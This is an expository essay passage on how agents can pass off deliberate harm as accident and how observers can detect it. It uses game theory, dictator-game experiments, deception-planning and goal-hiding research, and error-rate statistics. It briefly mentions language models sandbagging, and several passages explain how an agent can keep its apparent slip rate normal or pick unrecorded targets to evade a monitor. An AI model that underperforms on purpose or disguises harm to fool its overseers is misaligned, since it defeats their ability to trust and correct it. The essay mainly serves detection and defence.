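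This arrangement could work even if B never learns why A hit the stack, but the robots would need someone to enforce the payments and would have to agree on whether a collision had happened. Because the payment goes to the victim, B could profit by reporting collisions that never happened. A well-meaning robot that valued B's cooperation at 10 would rather pay 6 for an invented collision than lose that cooperation. Sending the payment to a third party would remove this incentive, but B would then have to rebuild its stack without compensation.

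## Deliberate harm disguised as accident

A can exploit B's forgiveness by hitting the stack on purpose and blaming the brake, just as B could exploit compensation by inventing collisions. If B excuses harm as often as honest errors occur, a hostile agent can do harm about that often without consequences.

### How much harm leniency allows

Suppose noise turns 5% of an honest partner's moves into defections, and B keeps cooperating as long as defections stay at 5% of rounds. Over 200 rounds, the honest partner defects by accident about ten times. A hostile partner unaffected by noise can defect ten times on purpose. Each defection gives it 5 points instead of 3 and gives B 0 instead of 3, so if noise doesn't affect B's moves either, the hostile partner finishes with 620 points and B with 570. An honest partner that defected ten times by accident would have the same record and score.

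A hostile partner that also slips can defect deliberately less often, because its accidental defections count toward the total that B tolerates. It can use only the margin that B allows above 5%, which B needs because an honest partner will sometimes slip more often than that by chance. If B tolerates defections in 10% of rounds, the partner can choose to defect in 5.6% of rounds.

Some forgiving strategies allow far more deliberate harm. Tit for Two Tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, so a player who defects every second round never provokes it. Without noise, that player averages 4 points a round and its victim averages 1.5. Generous Tit for Tat avoids this by forgiving only a third of defections, so a single deliberate defection gains nothing on average. If it forgave 90% of them, perhaps because 90% of the defections it met were accidents, each deliberate defection would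 gain an average of 1.7 points.

Outside the game, a hostile agent can also choose its targets. Suppose one stack in 20 takes 600 minutes to rebuild and the rest take 60. Over 200 trips, B loses about 870 minutes in total to ten accidental collisions, but 6,000 minutes to ten deliberate collisions that all hit 600-minute stacks.

### What people do when chance could take the blame

Economists have used the dictator game to test whether people rely on this kind of cover. In the game, a "dictator" divides money with a recipient who has no say. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, gave dictators a choice between a selfish division and a fairer one. When the recipient could tell that the dictator had chosen the division, most dictators picked the fairer one.

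In the plausible-deniability version, a computer cut off dictators who did not decide quickly enough and picked one of the two divisions at random. The recipient could not tell whether the dictator or the computer had chosen, and dictators were significantly less generous. Some let the computer cut them off even though they seem to have had enough time to choose.

Dana and colleagues concluded that many people act fairly because they dislike appearing unfair, either to others or to themselves. Their results therefore don't show how much of the selfishness arose because dictators could hide it from the recipient. In another version, dictators could avoid finding out how their choice would affect the recipient, and many did. Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed that result in a double-blind experiment. The dictators who avoided finding out resemble a robot that deliberately avoids measuring the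 gap.

Andreoni and Bernheim (2009) varied the amount of cover. Their dictators each divided $20, and everyone in the room learned how much each recipient received. With a probability of 0, 25, 50 or 75%, chance overrode the dictator's choice. In one condition, with 29 pairs, an override gave the recipient either $1 or $19 with equal probability. Nobody else could tell whether the dictator or chance had decided. These were the dictators' own choices:

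| Chance of an override | Gave nothing | Gave $1 | Split equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17% | 3% | 69% |
| 75% | 10% | 48% | 34% |

The share of dictators who gave $1 or less rose from about a fifth to nearly three-fifths. Giving nothing would have revealed the dictator's choice, because chance never produced that result in this condition. Giving $1 hid the choice well. With a 75% chance of an override, 37.5% of recipients would get $1 by chance and another 12% would get it from a selfish dictator, so a recipient who got $1 should have seen a 76% probability that it came from chance.

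In the other condition, an override gave the recipient either nothing or the full $20. Without overrides, 30% of dictators gave nothing and 57% split the money equally. The share giving nothing rose as overrides became more likely, and nobody gave $1 at any probability. Dictators in the first condition therefore seem to have given $1 because an override could have produced the same amount, giving up a dollar to disguise their choice.

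The experiment was small, and each dictator made choices at all four probabilities, which may have drawn attention to the plausible deniability. Giving a stingy gift is also different from attacking someone. *Wigglers and the Willing*, a larger study of people in Colombia and the United States, reports that a sizable minority of participants exploited plausible deniability and that the sums involved were small.

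### Planning around an observer's inference

The dictators could easily disguise their choices as chance because they knew which amounts chance might produce. An agent facing a more complicated observer can predict what the observer will infer from each possible action and choose accordingly. Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, built a program that does this for animated films. The program simulates a viewer who uses inverse planning to infer the characters' goals, and searches for movements that will give that viewer a chosen belief.

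The characters are a robot and a walking cube of cheese in a kitchen with a pink tile and a green tile. In one scene, the program had to make the robot harm the cheese in a way that looked like a mistake. It searched for movements that would hinder the cheese if it wanted the green tile but help it if it wanted the pink one. In the resulting scene, the cheese moves to green, and the robot pushes it towards pink. When the cheese tries to return, the robot guides it back to pink. A saboteur could use the same kind of search to make an attack on B's crates look like the result of a false inventory.

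In a separate physics simulation, the program made a hopping figure appear to stumble and recover. To keep chance events believable, it also lowered a scene's score if the success rate of the cheese's attempts to move differed from the expected 60%. Viewers might otherwise have found a long run of failures contrived. A hostile agent that wanted to pass off attacks as slips would likewise have to keep the rate of apparent slips close to normal.

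Chandra and colleagues showed that such planning can influence people. An average of 73% of viewers recognised that a robot was helping when the program designed the scene to show this, compared with 6% when the robot simply pursued the goal of helping. In another test, the hopping figure pretended to struggle with a light box, and 95.7% of viewers judged the box heavier than another of the same weight. The viewer studies didn't include the staged mistake or the stumble. The program also controlled the whole scene, including whether the cheese's moves succeeded, whereas a real saboteur controls only its own actions.

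An agent can also learn to hide its aims without a model of the observer. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained agents to maximise

$$J = \mathbb{E}[r] + \beta\, I(A;G \mid S)$$

where r is the agent's reward and I(A;G | S) measures how much its action A reveals about its goal G to someone who knows the state S. A positive β encourages the agent to reveal its goal, and a negative β encourages it to hide it. (This β has nothing to do with the one in the Boltzmann model.) The training penalises a hiding agent for behaving differently from its average behaviour across all goals.

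In a small grid, the goal was in one of the two top corners. An agent trained to hide which one went up as far as it could and turned only when it had to, which took no extra time. A second agent had to infer the goal by watching the first, and took about 30% longer to reach it than when the first agent had trained to reveal it. In another game, hiding the goal required a detour to fetch a key that opened both doors, and the agent took the detour on about half of initialisations. The disguise worked even though the observers had trained with the agents they were watching.

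The formula also limits how much harm an agent can disguise as accident. If I(A;G | S) is zero, a hostile agent behaves like a friendly one in every state, so it harms B no more often than friendly agents do by accident. But this holds only if B knows everything A responds to. If B doesn't record which stacks are expensive, A can hit those and avoid the rest while its overall collision rate looks normal.

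B can make similar mistakes with physical evidence. Suppose 80% of accidental collisions leave skid marks but only 5% of attacks do. Skid marks would then lower the probability of hostility from 68% to 12%. If attackers learn to leave skid marks 80% of the time too, the marks no longer help distinguish attacks from accidents, and the probability should stay at 68%. An observer that still uses the old figures will mistake most attacks for accidents.

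Language models can also underperform deliberately, so that an intentional failure looks like a lack of ability.

### Counting the accidents

If B knows how often honest agents err, it can look for agents that err more often. Suppose honest robots hit the stack on 5% of trips, and a hostile robot adds disguised attacks that raise its rate to 10%. In n trips, an honest robot has an average of 0.05n collisions, with a standard deviation of √(0.05 × 0.95 × n). The hostile robot's expected excess is also 0.05n, which reaches three standard deviations when

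$$0.05n = 3\sqrt{0.0475\,n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = \frac{9 \times 0.0475}{0.05^2} = 171$$

After 171 trips, B would expect 8.55 collisions from an honest robot and 17.1 from the hostile one. If B raises the alarm at 18 collisions, it will by then catch slightly fewer than half of such hostile robots and wrongly flag about one honest robot in 400. B needs roughly 630 trips to catch about 98% of these hostile robots with a three-standard-deviation threshold.

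For an honest error rate ε and an excess δ, the general formula is

$$n = \frac{9\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{\delta^2}$$

A hostile robot that adds only one percentage point to its collision rate would take 4,275 trips to reach the same threshold. It would do less harm per trip but more in total before B noticed, because it would make about 43 disguised attacks instead of 9. A hostile robot could also spread its attacks among victims. If ten robots each saw a tenth of the 171 trips, each would expect fewer than two collisions, so they would have to pool their records to notice the excess.

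An excess of collisions doesn't prove intent either, since a robot with a worn brake might also collide on 10% of trips. B can use the count to decide which robots to inspect or keep away from its crates, but it needs other evidence to determine why the collisions happened.

Counting works badly for rare, severe harms. Suppose honest robots start a fire once in 10,000 trips and a hostile robot doubles that rate. By the formula, B would need about 90,000 trips to detect the difference, and would expect 18 fires in that time, half of them deliberate. A robot that needs only one fire would achieve its aim long before then. B has to prevent such harms by limiting what A can reach, and investigate separately any that still occur.

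### Punishing every bad outcome

B could remove the advantage of a disguise by responding to all harm in the same way. Green and Porter (1984) studied a rule of this kind in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*. In their model, firms secretly agree to produce less to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not the others' output, so a low price might mean that another firm has cheated by producing more, or only that demand has fallen.

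The firms agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then resume the agreement. In equilibrium, no firm cheats, because the gain from producing more is no greater than the expected loss from setting off a price war. Price wars still happen when demand is low. The firms know that nobody has cheated, but if they ignored low prices, cheating would become profitable. During a price war, no firm can gain by being the only one to restrict its output.

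The prisoner's dilemma shows how this hurts honest players. Suppose noise flips 5% of moves, and both players defect for k rounds after either is seen to defect. A deliberate defection gains about 1.76 points at once and raises the chance of triggering punishment from 10% to 95%. On average, the added risk lowers the defector's score by 1.40 points with one round of punishment and 2.58 points with two, so it takes two rounds to deter defection.

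Under the two-round rule, honest players average 2.65 points a round, compared with 2.95 if they always meant to cooperate and never punished anyone. They spend about one round in six punishing each other, even though every defection they punish was an accident. The rule also assumes that players care only about their own points, so a player who wanted B to lose points might defect anyway.

Liability without fault would waste less than the punishment rounds, because it transfers the loss from B to A's contractor, whereas the punishment rounds make both players worse off. Suppose A's contractor must pay B for the full 60 minutes after every collision, whatever caused it. If an honest robot collides on 5% of trips, its contractor pays for an average of 3 minutes per trip. If the contractor gains 10 minutes from each delay to B, it loses 50 minutes from a deliberate collision, and disguising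 the collision as an accident doesn't reduce the payment.

Many societies already apply strict liability to some harms. Because everyone has to pay, though, B can't use the payment to judge whether A means well, unlike the voluntary compensation in the previous section. The rule also fails if A gains more from the harm than it has to pay, if B can't establish that A caused the harm, or if the damage exceeds what A's contractor can afford. The last problem is most serious for severe harms, which counting also can't catch in time. Requiring a large deposit in advance would help, but honest contractors would have to pay it too.

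### Errors that always favour the agent

The direction of an agent's errors can reveal more than their number. Suppose A and B share a loading bay, and A records how many minutes each of them has used it. Honest errors occur in 5% of records, and half of them favour A. B could count all errors, count only those that favour A, or calculate the share of errors that favour A. The table shows how many records B needs before the expected excess reaches three standard deviations:

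| What B measures | A adds false records to its honest errors, for a 10% error rate | A makes only false records, at a 5% rate |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 171 | Never |
| Errors that favour A | 88 | 351 |
| Share of errors that favour A | 360 | 180 |

An agent that keeps to the honest error rate can pass the first test indefinitely, but after 180 records it would have about nine errors, all in its favour. The chance that nine honest errors would all favour the agent is 1 in 512. If the agent instead adds false records to its honest errors, B does best by counting the errors that favour A. B must know the honest error rate to use either this count or the count of all errors. To use the share of errors that favour A, it only needs to know how often honest errors do so.

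Checking whether an agent's errors tend to help it can't distinguish accidents from deliberate harm if every possible error helps the agent. In the noisy prisoner's dilemma, every slip by a player who meant to cooperate raises that player's score, so an honest player's slips would all look suspicious. The check requires a task where errors can also hurt the agent.

Honest agents may also make one-sided errors. A may check its records carefully when they seem to favour B but overlook errors in its own favour. That would be careless or biased, but A need not have falsified anything. PsyPost's *Ambiguous situations make it easier to justify ethical transgressions* describes an experiment in which people interpreted ambiguous information in ways that benefited them. The effect did not appear when the researchers paid them for accuracy.

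To defeat the test by restoring an even balance, a hostile agent would have to match every false record in its favour with one that favours B. If the amounts were equal, it would gain nothing. It could profit by making the errors in its favour larger, so B should compare the amounts as well as the number of errors. B could also change who benefits from the errors, for example by charging A the same fee however long it used the bay. If A's errors then stopped favouring it, B would have good evidence that the incentive had caused them, though not that A had falsified the records on purpose.
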